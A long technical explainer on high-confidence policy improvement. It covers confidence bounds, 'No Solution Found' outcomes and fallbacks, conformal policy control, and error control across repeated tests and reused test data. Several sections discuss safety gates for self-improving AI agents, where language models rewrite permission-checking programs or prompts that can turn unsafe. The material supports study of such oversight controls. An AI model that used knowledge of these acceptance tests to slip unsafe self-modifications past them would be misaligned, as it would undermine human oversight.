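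*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* tests a candidate language model by scoring the harmfulness of its responses and computing a t-test upper bound on the average score. The paper notes that the bound is exact only if the average is normally distributed, argues that this is reasonable for large samples, and gives a version with Hoeffding's inequality in an appendix. If most responses are harmless and a few are very harmful, the scores have a long upper tail. The t-test bound then falls below the true average too often, so too many unsafe models pass. A designer who wants to rule out rare, severe harms should therefore use a bound that is valid for any sample size, or at least check the t-test on simulated scores with a realistic tail.

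### Bounds based on betting

Some newer bounds are valid for any sample size and usually tighter than Hoeffding's. *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2020) explains the idea behind them as a game. A gambler bets repeatedly against the claim that the mean is a particular number. If the claim is true, the gambler can't expect to make money, so a large profit is evidence that the claim is false.

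For the help pages, the claim is that "always A" has a performance of 0.5. The gambler starts with 1 unit, goes through the test visits one at a time, and multiplies the current wealth by

1 + λ(X − 0.5)

where X is the weighted return and λ is the size of the bet. With λ = 0.1, the wealth grows by 15% when X is 2 and shrinks by 5% when X is 0. If the claim is true, X is 2 a quarter of the time, and the expected change is 0.25 × 15% − 0.75 × 5% = 0. The expected final wealth is then 1, so the chance of ending with 20 or more is at most 1/20. (If the performance is below 0.5, the gambler loses on average and the chance is smaller still.) The company can therefore accept the candidate when the wealth reaches 1/δ = 20.

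The true performance is 0.6, so the company expects 240 values of 2 among the 800. The final wealth would then be 1.15²⁴⁰ × 0.95⁵⁶⁰, or about 124. The gambler needs at least 231 values of 2 to end with at least 20, so the policy passes the test about 77% of the time, compared with about 66% using Hoeffding's bound.

The gambler does even better by stopping early. Jean Ville proved in 1939 that if the claim is true, the chance that the wealth *ever* reaches 20 is also at most 1/20. So the company can accept the candidate if the wealth reaches 20 at any point in the 800 visits, as long as it fixed the order of the visits beforehand. This happens about 85% of the time, typically after about 500 visits. That is close to the t-test's 92%, and it doesn't require assuming that anything is normally distributed.

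To get a lower bound instead of a single yes or no, the analyst plays one game for each possible performance value. The bound is the lowest value for which the wealth has not reached 1/δ.

Waudby-Smith and Ramdas assume that the values lie in a known range. With importance weights, it's enough that the values can't be negative, because a gambler who bets only on high values can't lose more than their current wealth. *Off-policy Confidence Sequences* (2021) used this to construct lower bounds on a policy's performance for rewards between 0 and 1, without a known limit on the weights. The gambler may choose each bet using earlier records but not the current one, and a poor choice loosens the bound without making it invalid.

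Bounds that hold at every moment are called *anytime-valid*. An ordinary bound is valid only for a sample size fixed in advance. Waudby-Smith and colleagues point out that if an analyst collects more data because a result was inconclusive, the sample size depends on the data, and an ordinary bound no longer has its stated confidence. With an anytime-valid bound, the company can check after each visit and deploy the new policy as soon as it passes. Waudby-Smith and colleagues' methods also allow the logging policy to change in response to earlier data. When they tuned the bets for a fixed sample size, their intervals were much narrower in a simulation than those from the 2015 truncated method, although they say the comparison was not comprehensive.

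The size of the bet still matters, and the best size depends on the unknown variance. Ryu, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Offline Contextual Bandits with Second-Order Bounds*, avoid choosing a size by splitting the initial unit among all possible constant bets. The combined wealth is at least the best single bet's wealth divided by √(π(n + 1)), where n is the number of records and π ≈ 3.14. They also prove how quickly the bound approaches the true performance, which *Off-policy Confidence Sequences* had left open. The gap is smaller when the weighted returns have a smaller standard deviation, even if the weights have no upper limit.

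Ryu and colleagues chose the policy with the highest lower bound from 48 candidates. They used three data sets at three sizes, with 50 repetitions each. Selecting with their bound gave the best policies, or policies statistically indistinguishable from the best, in all nine cases, and its advantage was clearest with little data. This is encouraging but indirect evidence for a safety test, because the test requires the bound to exceed a baseline and the experiments only measured how well it selects among policies.

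On the help pages, not having to choose a bet makes the test harder to pass. With 800 records, the divisor is about 50, so under the simple version of the bound that the researchers used in their experiments, the best single bet has to reach a wealth of 1,000 instead of 20. "Always A" then needs an average of about 0.617 to pass, which happens only 31% of the time. A company with a training split can do better by using it to choose λ.

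Other methods assume something about the tail. *Log-Sum-Exponential Estimator for Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2025) replaces the average with a formula that gives less influence to very large values. The method allows unbounded rewards, but assumes that the expected value of (wR)^(1+ε) is below some limit, for an ε between 0 and 1. This cannot be confirmed from a log, because one rare trajectory missing from the log could push the true value above any limit.

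### Estimators with less noise

A tighter bound makes better use of the values from step 1. It is also possible to replace them with values that vary less.

*Self-normalised* estimators, such as the weighted importance sampling described earlier, are less noisy but biased, so the bounds above do not apply to them directly. Ryu and colleagues list the basic self-normalised estimator among methods without a guarantee for finite samples, but also cite later work that derives valid bounds for it. These estimators also ignore records with zero weight, so they are risky for the safety test unless a bound accounts for both this and the bias.

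*Doubly robust* estimators use a prediction of the return and weight only the error in that prediction. For a single decision, each record gives

X = (predicted return under the new policy) + w × (R − predicted return for the logged action)

If the weights are correct and the prediction for each record doesn't use that record, the average of these values is unbiased even if the prediction is poor. A good prediction makes the values less variable. Suppose the company uses its training split to predict that version A succeeds 60% of the time. Each test visit that showed A then gives 0.6 + 2(R − 0.6), which is 1.4 or −0.6, and each visit that showed B gives 0.6. The standard deviation falls from 0.92 to 0.69, and the chance that "always A" passes the t-test rises from 92% to 99%.

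Hoeffding's bound would be no tighter, since the values still have a range of 2. The truncated and betting bounds require values with a known lower limit, but a doubly robust value can be very negative when weights are large. Waudby-Smith and colleagues solve this by capping the prediction at k divided by the weight, so that no value is below −k. A larger k makes more use of the prediction and gives tighter bounds in large samples, but looser ones in small samples.

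Predictions help the test most when episodes are long. Radi, Hanna and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Evaluation For Offline Learning*, trained policies on mountain car data and used a bootstrap to test whether these beat the policy that had produced the data. In each of ten rounds, they collected 300 new trajectories, used 20 for training and kept the rest for the test. With weighted importance sampling, the test never detected an improvement, even when the new policy was clearly better. It did detect improvements with a doubly robust estimator and with one that simulated the new policy in a model fitted to the data. For one learning algorithm, both did so by the fourth round.

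Purely model-based estimates avoid importance weights, which is why *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) proposes them for fields such as robotics where data are scarce. But their accuracy depends on the model, and the patient model in the diabetes simulation was too rough. A bootstrap measures how much the estimate would vary with different data, but it doesn't reveal an error that the model makes on every data set. *PERRY* (2025) instead combines real and synthetic data to construct confidence intervals.

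### Choosing among the bounds

Recent papers differ on which bound to use. Ryu and colleagues favour betting because it is valid for any sample size and needs no tuning. Applied papers mostly accept approximate guarantees. The language-model work above uses the t-test, and *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* proves only that its method does no harm in the limit of large samples. Prinster and colleagues control the expected loss instead. They describe high-probability bounds like those in this section as more conservative but more protective against the worst outcomes.

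*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises practitioners to look at the whole confidence interval, not just the estimate. It says that a narrow interval centred above the old policy's performance suggests that deployment is safe, while a wide one means that the data don't support confident claims. The Seldonian test is stricter than this advice about narrow intervals, because it requires the lower end of the interval, not just the centre, to reach the old policy's performance.

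For short episodes, a betting bound with the bet chosen on the training split is a strong default, because it loses little power compared with the t-test and its guarantee is exact. For long episodes, the analyst should first reduce the noise by using a doubly robust estimator or choosing a candidate closer to the old policy. When nearly half of all test splits contain no trajectory that matches the candidate, no valid bound can accept it reliably.

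Thomas and colleagues defend the approximate bounds by arguing that all the methods assume the future will resemble the period in which the log was collected. If visitors or patients are changing, that assumption may be much less accurate than treating an average of many values as normally distributed. The argument is persuasive for lower bounds on returns, where skew usually makes the t-test cautious. It is weaker for upper bounds on rare harms, where the t-test can fail nine times as often as permitted even if the population stays the same.

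## When the procedure returns no solution

If the candidate fails the safety test, the procedure returns "No Solution Found" (NSF) and the current policy normally stays in use. The procedure needs this option because, with too little data, no algorithm that always returns a new policy can meet the safety guarantee.

Suppose the help-page company has a log of only ten visits and must choose between "always A" and "always B". Either A solves 60% of problems and B solves 40%, or the other way round. A visit counts as evidence for A if A succeeded or B failed, and for B otherwise. The best rule is to follow the majority and toss a coin if tied, but this still picks the worse page 27% of the time. About 65 visits would bring that down to 5%. If the success rates were 51% and 49%, it would take about 6,800 visits. However large the log is, some differences are so small that a forced choice is little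 better than a coin toss. The company could also keep showing both pages at random, but that amounts to refusing to choose.

Thomas and colleagues add "No Solution Found" (NSF) to the set of possible solutions Θ and define g(NSF) ≤ 0 for every constraint, so that returning NSF never counts as a failure. Their 2017 version prints the condition as g(NSF) > 0, which is evidently a mistake, because it would make every return of NSF a failure. NSF is a separate element because Θ need not contain the policy already in use. For example, a doctor's judgement may not match any formula in Θ.

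### Why the solution rate matters

An algorithm that always returns NSF satisfies the guarantee for any δ, even zero. Thomas and colleagues call it "trivially Seldonian" and leave the designer to rule it out with an objective that gives a low value to algorithms that rarely return a solution.

A low failure rate therefore means little without the solution rate. With a failure rate of 1%, half of the returned policies are unacceptable if the solution rate is 2%, but about one in 80 if the solution rate is 80%. In their experiments with classifiers, Thomas and colleagues plot accuracy, solution rate and failure rate side by side for each amount of data. Sawarni and colleagues report how often their algorithm returns a worse policy, how often it returns a better one, and how much value it gains.

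### What a refusal can mean

When the procedure returns no solution, the candidate may still be better than the baseline. "Always A" is better by 0.1, but with 800 test visits and Hoeffding's bound, it fails the safety test about a third of the time.

After a failed test, the Seldonian Toolkit sets `passed_safety` to False and gives the solution as "NSF", according to a tutorial from Seldonian ML. Neither value shows why the candidate failed. The analyst should look for the reason in the training split, so that the test records don't influence the next candidate.

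| Possible cause | What the training split would show | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| Too little data | The estimated gain holds up in cross-validation, but the predicted bound reaches the baseline only with a larger test split | More data |
| Poor candidate | The score drops sharply on the folds set aside | A more restricted search |
| Loose bound | The predicted bound fails with one method and passes with another | A tighter valid bound or a less noisy estimator, for the next test |
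| Contradictory constraints | No policy meets every constraint, even with the margins for chance left out | Relaxing a constraint |
| No better policy | The best gain in cross-validation stays near zero as the data grow | Keeping the current policy |

A good candidate can also fail the test by bad luck, but the analyst can estimate how much data would have made it likely to pass. At δ = 0.05, a candidate with a gain of d and a standard deviation of σ needs about (2.49σ/d)² test records to pass 80% of the time. That is about 520 visits for "always A", and four times as many if the gain were half as large. She can also run the procedure on artificial logs of different sizes, resampled from the training split. The Seldonian Toolkit does this to choose a splitting ratio. If the procedure returns no solution less often as these logs grow, the real log was probably too small. This check is somewhat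 optimistic, because any lucky pattern in the training split also appears in the artificial logs.

Contradictory constraints can be hard to spot. Thomas and colleagues give an example in which a company predicts job applicants' aptitude from their résumés. The company wants both its average predictions and its average prediction errors to be similar for two groups. Each error is the prediction minus the true aptitude, so the gap in average predictions minus the gap in average errors equals the gap in average true aptitude. In their synthetic data, the gap in true aptitude is 2, on a scale from −3 to 3. At least one of the other two gaps must therefore be 1 or more, whatever model the company uses. If the company wants both below 0.05, a Seldonian algorithm should nearly always return NSF.

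The hardest thing to show is that no better policy exists. Some Seldonian algorithms are *consistent*, meaning that if some solution has g strictly below zero for every constraint, the probability of returning a solution approaches 1 as the data grow. If such an algorithm keeps returning no solution on larger and larger datasets, that suggests no such solution exists. A tutorial from UMass mentions a proof of consistency for an algorithm similar to its own, but leaves open whether its own algorithm is consistent. That algorithm's solution rate levels off at around 80%.

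The candidate search may explain that plateau. When the objective conflicts with a constraint, the search stops at a fixed number of margins from the limit. More data shrink the margin, so the search stops closer to the limit and the chance of passing stays the same. With the tutorial's 40/60 split and a doubled margin, a normal approximation gives a chance of about 85% at δ = 0.05 and 79% at δ = 0.1, regardless of the size of the log. An analyst who sees such a plateau should make the search more cautious instead of collecting more data.

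### When falling back is not harmless

Setting g(NSF) ≤ 0 is a convention, and it is reasonable only if nothing bad happens when the procedure returns no solution. Thomas and colleagues say that it suits problems where an existing policy can stay in place. They accept that their framework may not be viable where somebody has to make a decision and there is no such policy.

A new clinic with no dosing protocol has nothing to fall back on when the procedure returns NSF. Thomas and colleagues reject dropping the constraints when data are scarce. They mention a weaker standard, which requires only that the same data can't be used to show with high confidence that the returned solution is unacceptable. This reverses the burden of proof, so bad policies pass easily when data are scarce. With 100 test visits, a baseline of 0.5 and a normal approximation, "always B" would meet this standard about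 65% of the time, although its true performance is 0.4.

Falling back on the current policy also causes harm if that policy is unacceptable. Suppose the company wants complaints on at most 5% of visits and the current policy produces 8%. If the procedure returns NSF on 60% of data sets, the company ends up with an unacceptable policy at least 60% of the time. The guarantee still holds, because returning NSF is defined as acceptable.

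To avoid this, the company can test the fallback as well as the candidate. This is relatively easy because the fallback is the policy in use, so recent logs of it need no importance weights. If the company tests each policy at δ/2 and pauses the service when both fail, it runs an unacceptable policy with probability at most δ. A hospital can't stop treating patients, so it needs another fallback, such as a doctor's decision.

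### What happens when every candidate fails

*Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, October 2026), a study of self-improving agents, shows how much the choice of fallback after a rejection can matter. In the study, language models repeatedly rewrote small programs that check permissions before acting. In each round, the model proposed two new versions, and the researchers tested both along with the current one. They used ordinary pass-or-fail software tests without confidence bounds, so the results don't bear on the Seldonian guarantee.

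The researchers took 432 of these groups of three programs and changed only the rule for choosing among them. In 25 groups, no program passed all the tests. Keeping the current program left an unsafe program running in 14 of the 25 and a program that was incorrect in some other way in the other 11. Returning to the founder, the correct program at the start of each sequence, gave a correct program in all 25. The 14 unsafe cases came from only three sequences of edits, all by Qwen3 Coder, so they are not independent failures. In a separate comparison that started from programs already known to be unsafe, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced 14 rounds in which every program failed. Returning to the founder restored safety in all 14 rounds, while keeping the current program never did.

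The founder was a good fallback because it checked every request with the official permission service. Many later versions saved time by storing earlier answers, which became unsafe when somebody withdrew a permission and the program didn't detect the change. But old programs are not always safe, and in another experiment a new requirement made every earlier program invalid, including the founder. The model produced a valid program in the first round of repairs in 23 of the 24 sequences. In the other sequence it needed two rounds, so keeping the current program meant running an unsafe one for a round, which pausing avoided.

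A past test result can also go out of date. Zhang and colleagues examined the latest program in each of 72 sequences that had passed all the old tests, and found that after one change in the rules, 20 of these programs were unsafe and another 15 were incorrect in other ways. The researchers therefore favour returning to an earlier program that passes the current tests, and pausing if there is none. In their main experiment, this rule ended with a correct program in all 288 cases and still cut the cost of running the programs by an average of 43.5% compared with the founder. For a company using the Seldonian procedure, this means checking the fallback on recent data instead of relying on the test it passed when first adopted.

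### Refusing for some cases only

When the procedure returns No Solution Found (NSF), it rejects the whole candidate policy, even if the evidence for part of it is strong. The abstaining policies of Sawarni and colleagues avoid this by leaving some people on the current policy.

Suppose half of the help-page visitors are new and half are returning. A solves 60% of new visitors' problems and B solves 40%, while both solve 50% of returning visitors' problems. "Always A" raises performance by 0.05, and so does a policy that shows A to new visitors and keeps tossing a coin for returning ones. Under the second policy, returning visitors have an importance weight of 1, so their paired differences are all zero and add no noise. That policy needs about 270 test visits to pass the paired test, while "always A" needs about 540.

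The analyst has to use the training split to decide where to abstain. Like a full refusal, abstaining assumes that the current policy is acceptable for the people who continue to get it.

### Conformal Policy Control

The method that Prinster and colleagues published in March 2026, Conformal Policy Control, adjusts a new policy until its estimated risk is acceptable. *Risk* here means expected loss, such as the share of visits that lead to a complaint. The user chooses a limit α on the risk (not the mixing parameter) and supplies a safe policy π₀ whose risk is already within it. The method then limits how much more likely any action can become under the optimised policy π:

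π_β(a|x) ∝ min( π(a|x), β × π₀(a|x) )

The symbol ∝ means the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. A very small β gives the safe policy, and a large one gives the optimised policy.

Suppose page A now draws complaints on 10% of visits and page B on 2%. The safe policy tosses a coin, for a risk of 6%, and the optimised policy shows A 98% of the time, for a risk of 9.84%. If the company accepts 8%, it can show A on up to 75% of visits, which corresponds to β = 0.12. It doesn't know the complaint rates, so it has to choose β from data:

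1. Set aside calibration records that played no part in training the optimised policy.
2. Starting from the smallest β, weight each record by its probability under π_β divided by its probability under the policy that produced it.
3. Add one imaginary record with the largest possible weight and the worst possible loss, and compute the weighted average loss.
4. If the average is at most α, move to the next larger β. At the first one that fails, stop and use the previous value.

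With 1,000 calibration visits, and if the counts exactly match their expected values, this gives β = 0.11, and the company shows A on 73% of visits. To run the policy, the company can toss a coin to pick a page, always show A when it is picked, show B only 36% of the times it is picked, and otherwise toss again. The company can later change α without retraining either of the two policies.

The guarantee limits the average risk over all the calibration data sets that the company might have drawn:

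expected loss ≤ α + max(α, B − α) × ε

B is the largest possible loss, and ε is the average relative change in β when one calibration record replaces another. In the example, if swapping a record changed β by 1% on average, the guaranteed limit would be 8.9% instead of 8%. The theorem also assumes exact weights, but these require too much computation when the data come from several rounds of policies, so Prinster and colleagues approximate them.

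A high-probability guarantee is stricter. The company could obtain this guarantee by fixed-sequence testing, starting with the smallest share of A and stopping at the first one whose upper confidence bound exceeds 8%. The table compares the two methods on the same 1,000 visits, using normal approximations and δ = 0.05.

| Method | Visits shown A | True complaint rate | Data sets that lead to a rate above 8% |
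|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal Policy Control | 73% | 7.9% | about 45% |
| Fixed-sequence test | 58% | 6.6% | about 5% |

Conformal Policy Control uses page A more, but exceeds the limit on nearly half of data sets, usually by about a percentage point. That may be acceptable to a company that makes many such decisions and cares about total complaints. A hospital that will use one dosing policy for years has more reason to want the high-probability guarantee, because its policy depends on a single data set.

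Conformal Policy Control also returns the safe policy if no larger β passes. It therefore doesn't help when the current policy exceeds the limit and the user has no other safe policy to start from.

In one experiment, Prinster and colleagues had a small language model design sequences for an artificial test problem modelled on protein engineering. Without the method, more than 80% of its proposals soon broke the problem's rules. The method limited that share, and limits somewhat above 60% led to slightly better designs, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts. Such loose limits make sense only when a failed attempt does little harm, so the improvement may not carry over to problems where failures hurt people.

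## Repeating the procedure as data arrive

A company that keeps collecting data will want to run the procedure again, either because the first run returned NSF or because it found one improvement and the company hopes for another. But each run adds another chance of accepting a policy worse than the baseline. Suppose the company tests ten candidates on ten separate test splits at δ = 0.05, and each candidate is just below the baseline. Each passes 5% of the time, so the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

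Dividing δ = 0.05 by ten gives each test a permitted failure rate of 0.005. By the union bound, the chance of any error in the ten runs is at most 5%. With Hoeffding's inequality, the data needed for a given margin are proportional to ln(1/δ), so each test needs ln(200)/ln(20) ≈ 1.77 times as much data.

The same correction works for several candidates within one run. But when the company repeats the procedure, the result of one test affects which policy it runs next, what data that policy produces and which candidate the next search finds. If the company then tests that candidate on old test data, the candidate is no longer independent of the data used to test it.

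### Daedalus and Daedalus2

In their 2015 paper on policy improvement, Thomas and colleagues turn the five-line procedure into a loop called Daedalus, after the mythical father who told Icarus to be careful. It keeps a list of accepted policies, which at first contains only the initial policy, and repeats these steps:

1. Run the accepted policy with the highest predicted performance until it has produced β new trajectories.
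2. Add one fifth of them to the training split and the rest to the test split.
3. Choose a candidate on the training split and test it on the test split.
4. If the candidate passes, and its predicted performance is higher than that of every policy on the list, add it to the list and empty the test split.

Daedalus never empties the training split. It also keeps adding to the test split after refusing a candidate, because the same policy stays in use and the search still uses only the training split, so the refusal cannot influence the next candidate. When Daedalus accepts a candidate, it discards the old test split. That split helped to choose the new policy, which produces the next training data, so it indirectly influences every later candidate.

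Discarding data makes the margin of later tests wider than it needs to be. Suppose the help-page company collects 1,000 visits a month, puts 800 of them in the test split, and accepts a new policy every month. Each test then has only 800 visits. Daedalus2, the same algorithm without the discarding, would have 1,600 visits in the second month and 2,400 in the third. For weighted returns between 0 and 2, this reduces Hoeffding's margin from 0.087 to 0.061 and then 0.050.

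In exchange, Daedalus2 gives up the exact guarantee, because the second candidate is tested partly on data that influenced it. The first test split helps determine which policy runs next, and that policy's data shape the second candidate. Daedalus2 also uses the test split to predict which accepted policy is best, which adds a smaller dependence. Thomas and colleagues recommend Daedalus2 anyway. They argue that old test data do little to steer the search towards a policy that will score well on those same data, and that the caution of their exact bound should far outweigh the effect. The error rates below 0.6% described earlier come from Daedalus2 and support this view for the problems they tried. With the exact bound, Daedalus2 keeps its full guarantee until the first change of policy.

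### How errors add up over a run

The permitted failure rate in Daedalus, δ, applies to each iteration. The 2015 paper stated that the probability of accepting at least one unacceptable policy in k iterations was at most min{1, 2δ}, for any k. Thomas (2017) corrected this bound to min{1, kδ} in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015*. The corrected bound is the ordinary union bound and had already appeared in his dissertation.

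At δ = 0.05, the printed formula gives a limit of 10% for a run of any length. The corrected formula gives 50% for ten iterations and 100% for twenty, so at twenty it guarantees nothing about the run as a whole. If the tests were independent, the limit would be 1 − (1 − δ)ᵏ, or 40% for ten iterations and 64% for twenty. Thomas leaves open whether this tighter limit holds for Daedalus, because all its tests depend on the same training split.

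These limits describe the worst case, in which every candidate is borderline, but they matter for choosing β. Thomas and colleagues advise making β as small as computing time allows, and a smaller β means more tests for the same amount of data. A user who wants a guarantee for the whole run has to plan the number of tests or reduce δ as tests accumulate.

### Trying again after a refusal

Daedalus can keep its test split after a candidate policy fails the test because its search never uses that split. People usually do examine the test records after a failure, because the records seem to show what went wrong.

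Suppose versions A and B both solve 50% of problems for every kind of visitor, so no policy can beat the coin toss. "Always A" fails the test on 800 visits. The analyst then divides these visits into 20 groups of 40, for example by country, and builds a new policy that shows each group whichever version did better for that group in the test split. On those same 800 visits, the new policy's estimated gain averages about 0.09, although its true gain is zero. The margin of a paired t-test is 0.04, so the policy passes more than 99% of the time instead of 5%.

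The cleanest remedy is for the company to move the old test split into the training split, where the analyst can study it freely, and test the next candidate on new visits. The 20-group policy would then pass about 5% of the time, like any other borderline candidate.

Adding fresh visits to a failed test and running it again raises the chance of passing a bad candidate, even if the candidate stays the same. Suppose the company tests a borderline candidate on 800 visits and, if it fails, adds 800 more and repeats the t-test on all 1,600. The chance that the candidate passes one of the two tests is about 8%. The anytime-valid bounds described earlier avoid this problem. *Off-policy Confidence Sequences* applies them to "gated deployment", in which the company tracks a confidence interval for the difference between the new and current policies. It deploys the new policy once the whole interval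 is above zero, and discards it once the whole interval is below zero.

With ordinary bounds, the company has to decide how often to test. Using Hoeffding's inequality, it could test "always A" each month on 800 fresh visits at δ/2, or wait two months and test it once on 1,600 visits at δ. At least one of the two monthly tests accepts the policy about 80% of the time, while the single test accepts it about 95% of the time. But the first monthly test accepts it in 55% of cases, so waiting is better only if a month's delay matters little.

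### Spending the permitted failure rate

If the company knows that it will make ten attempts, it can give each one δ/10. If it doesn't know how many attempts there will be, it can use a schedule whose terms never add up to more than δ. One such schedule gives attempt k a permitted failure rate of

δₖ = δ / (k(k + 1))

Since 1/(k(k + 1)) = 1/k − 1/(k + 1), the terms of the sum cancel in pairs, and the total over infinitely many attempts is exactly δ. If at most K attempts are planned, a compromise is to test attempt k at level δ/(k × H), where H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K. The table shows how much data each attempt needs for the same Hoeffding margin, as a multiple of the data needed for a single test at δ = 0.05.

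| Attempt | Equal shares, 10 planned | Declining shares, 10 planned | Unlimited schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.77 | 1.36 | 1.23 |
| 2 | 1.77 | 1.59 | 1.60 |
| 10 | 1.77 | 2.13 | 2.57 |
| 100 | – | – | 4.08 |

The unlimited schedule suits a company that expects to find its largest improvements early. The first attempt needs 23% more data than a single test, and even the hundredth needs only about four times as much.

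*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for self-improving programs that uses such a schedule. A Gödel machine is a theoretical program, proposed by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is useful. The statistical version replaces the proof with a test of each new version against the current one, whereas Daedalus normally keeps the initial policy's estimated performance as its baseline. Its δ limits the probability of ever accepting a change that is not an improvement, while the δ in Daedalus applies to one iteration. Wu and colleagues note that the 2015 work already covers repeated improvement, and they don't claim better results.

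Their protocol includes bookkeeping rules that would suit any repeated use of the Seldonian procedure. Before any test result appears, the user freezes the candidate and the test rule and records the attempt's share of δ as used. Failed and interrupted attempts also use up their share. Restarting the program does not reset the attempt count, and several candidates in one round count as several attempts unless a joint test covers them.

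The experiments give mixed support for controlling the error over the whole run. In one, programs chose settings for numerical integration over 40 rounds. Accepting whatever looked better on eight trial problems led to at least one harmful change in 76.5% of 2,000 runs. The Statistical Gödel Machine accepted no harmful changes, but used about nine times as many evaluations. Testing every change at a constant 5% level also let through no harmful changes, with fewer evaluations than the Statistical Gödel Machine. In a set of artificial problems, the constant 5% rule accepted a useless or harmful change in 3.4% to 4.0% of runs, compared with at most 0.2% for the Statistical Gödel Machine. Nearly all of those changes had no effect, and the constant rule ended with better programs because it accepted more real improvements.

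So when few candidates are borderline, a constant δ can do far better than the 40% calculation suggests. A strict schedule is easier to justify when a single bad change would be serious.

Wu and colleagues also trained an image classifier and made two attempts to improve it. The first, at δ₁ = 0.025, compared the current and new versions on 25,000 random draws from a pool of images. Only the new version was right on 3,941 draws and only the current version on 954, so the program accepted the change. In the second attempt, at δ₂ = 0.0083, those counts were 401 and 405, so the program kept its current version. The experiment shows that the protocol can run on a real model, but two attempts are too few to measure an error rate. Wu and colleagues treat their longer training runs as exploratory because some of the reported acceptances lack supporting bounds.

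#### When the budget runs out

A declining schedule of permitted failure rates makes late improvements hard to accept. Wu and colleagues calculate that with a modest true gain and at most 512 observations, their test accepts a change 29% of the time at a permitted failure rate of 0.05, but only 5% of the time at the rate for the tenth attempt. A better test would help only a little, because no valid test could exceed 15% at that rate. They also prove that if every attempt uses a limited number of win-or-lose comparisons, the program will accept only finitely many changes, even in an infinite run. Statisticians call this "alpha-death". Collecting more data for later attempts can avoid it, and the table shows that the amount has to grow only slowly.

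Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, weaken the guarantee instead. One of their policies limits the expected number of bad approvals within a moving window, such as the latest 15 time points. Each test uses part of the budget, which becomes available again when the test leaves the window, so the manufacturer can keep testing indefinitely. Bad approvals can still accumulate over the product's life, but only at a limited rate.

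All such schedules depend on the tests staying valid. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that the usual methods control the error over a long series of updates only if the data have the same distribution throughout.

### Reusing a hidden test split

Fresh test data may be too expensive, especially in medicine. A company can reuse one test split if the people and programs that choose candidates learn only whether each candidate passed, not its score or the records on which it did badly.

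Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, explain why this works by drawing the possible histories as a tree. The first candidate is chosen without using the test split. The developer will propose one second candidate if the first passes and another if it fails, then one of four third candidates, and so on. Over ten rounds, the tree contains at most 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 tests. The test split determines which path the developer takes through the tree, but not which candidates are on it, so a union bound over all 1,023 tests limits the chance of any error.

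Under Hoeffding's inequality, reusing one test split at δ/1,023 per test requires 3.3 times as much data as a single test at δ. Using ten fresh test splits at δ/10 each would require 17.7 times as much in total. Reuse therefore requires much less data, provided that only the pass or fail result of each test is revealed.

The same argument limits the worst-case chance of an error for Daedalus2, if it ranks its accepted policies on the training split alone. Three iterations could involve up to seven different tests, so the chance of an error is at most 7δ, compared with 3δ for Daedalus. The limit roughly doubles with every iteration. Thomas and colleagues' belief that the dependence is harmless therefore depends on how searches usually behave, and it could be wrong for a search designed to exploit the test results.

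Feng, Pennello and colleagues found ways to waste less of δ. When a candidate passes, their method reassigns the candidate's share of δ to later tests. It also groups each streak of failures and accounts for the tendency of successive versions of a model to make the same mistakes.

For long runs, it helps to give less of δ to unlikely histories. Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, count histories by the number of acceptances. With K candidates in each round, there are C(t − 1, p) × Kᵖ possible histories with p acceptances before round t, where C(t − 1, p) is the number of ways to choose which rounds they occurred in. Their method, REUSE, gives each comparison in round t a permitted failure rate of

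δ / [ t(t + 1) × (p + 1)(p + 2) × C(t − 1, p) × Kᵖ⁺¹ ]

With one candidate per round, the 200th test after three acceptances needs about 10 times as much data as a single test at δ = 0.05. Dividing δ equally over the whole tree of possible accept/reject outcomes for 200 rounds would require 47 times as much data as the single test.

Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on a program that classifies forest types, with a language model proposing up to eight changes in each of 200 rounds. They ran each method 30 times with a reused test set of 2,000 examples. Accepting the best-looking change each time led to 75 false improvements, nearly a fifth of those accepted. REUSE accepted about 96 changes, none of them false, and its final program was just as good. A rule that divided δ equally among all 1,600 comparisons without allowing for the histories also produced no false improvements, but it accepted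 far fewer changes and gained only a third as much. REUSE's advantage over that rule probably comes from allocating more of δ to the early rounds. The experiment is therefore good evidence for this allocation, but it doesn't show that ignoring the histories causes errors in practice.

### Losses that build up between versions

Even if every test gives the right answer, repeated updates can cause harm when each one is allowed to make something slightly worse. Suppose the company lets each update raise the share of visits that lead to complaints by half a percentage point if the new policy solves more problems. After ten updates, that share could rise from 2% to 7%, although every update met the limit.

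This can happen in the 2019 framework if the user adds a tolerance, because the constraint function compares each new policy with the one that produced the data. When the company repeats the procedure, that is the latest policy, so the reference changes with every update unless the company keeps comparing against the original policy.

Drug regulators call the gradual decline "bio-creep". In 2019, Feng and colleagues simulated a manufacturer whose updates alternately reduced one of two accuracy measures by 2.5 percentage points and raised the other by 1.25. Each update was acceptable compared with the previous version because the tolerance was 5 points, but every two updates left both measures 1.25 points lower. An approval policy that compared each update only with the latest approved version consistently let both measures decline, while comparing each update with all the approved versions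 kept the decline under control.

#### Choosing a reference that does not fall

Hamm and Zhang (2026), in *TAME*, study the same problem in prompt editing. A language model repeatedly rewrites the instructions, or prompt, that another model follows, and an acceptance rule decides whether each new prompt replaces the old one. The prompt plays the part of a policy, and it has to handle several categories of tasks. TAME accepts a new prompt only if its average score rises by a required margin and its score in every category is no more than η below a reference. Hamm and Zhang compare three references:

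- the current prompt's score
- the starting prompt's score
- the best score that any accepted prompt has had in that category, called the record

In one example, the scores are known exactly and η is 0.02. Category 1 starts at 0.50 and category 2 at 0.10. The first six edits raise category 1 to 0.80. Each later edit lowers category 1 by 0.019 and raises category 2 by 0.035, so the average always improves.

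| Reference | Later edits accepted | Final score, category 1 | Final average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current prompt | 25 of 25 | 0.325 | 0.650 |
| Starting prompt | 16 of 25 | 0.496 | 0.578 |
| Record | 1 of 25 | 0.781 | 0.458 |

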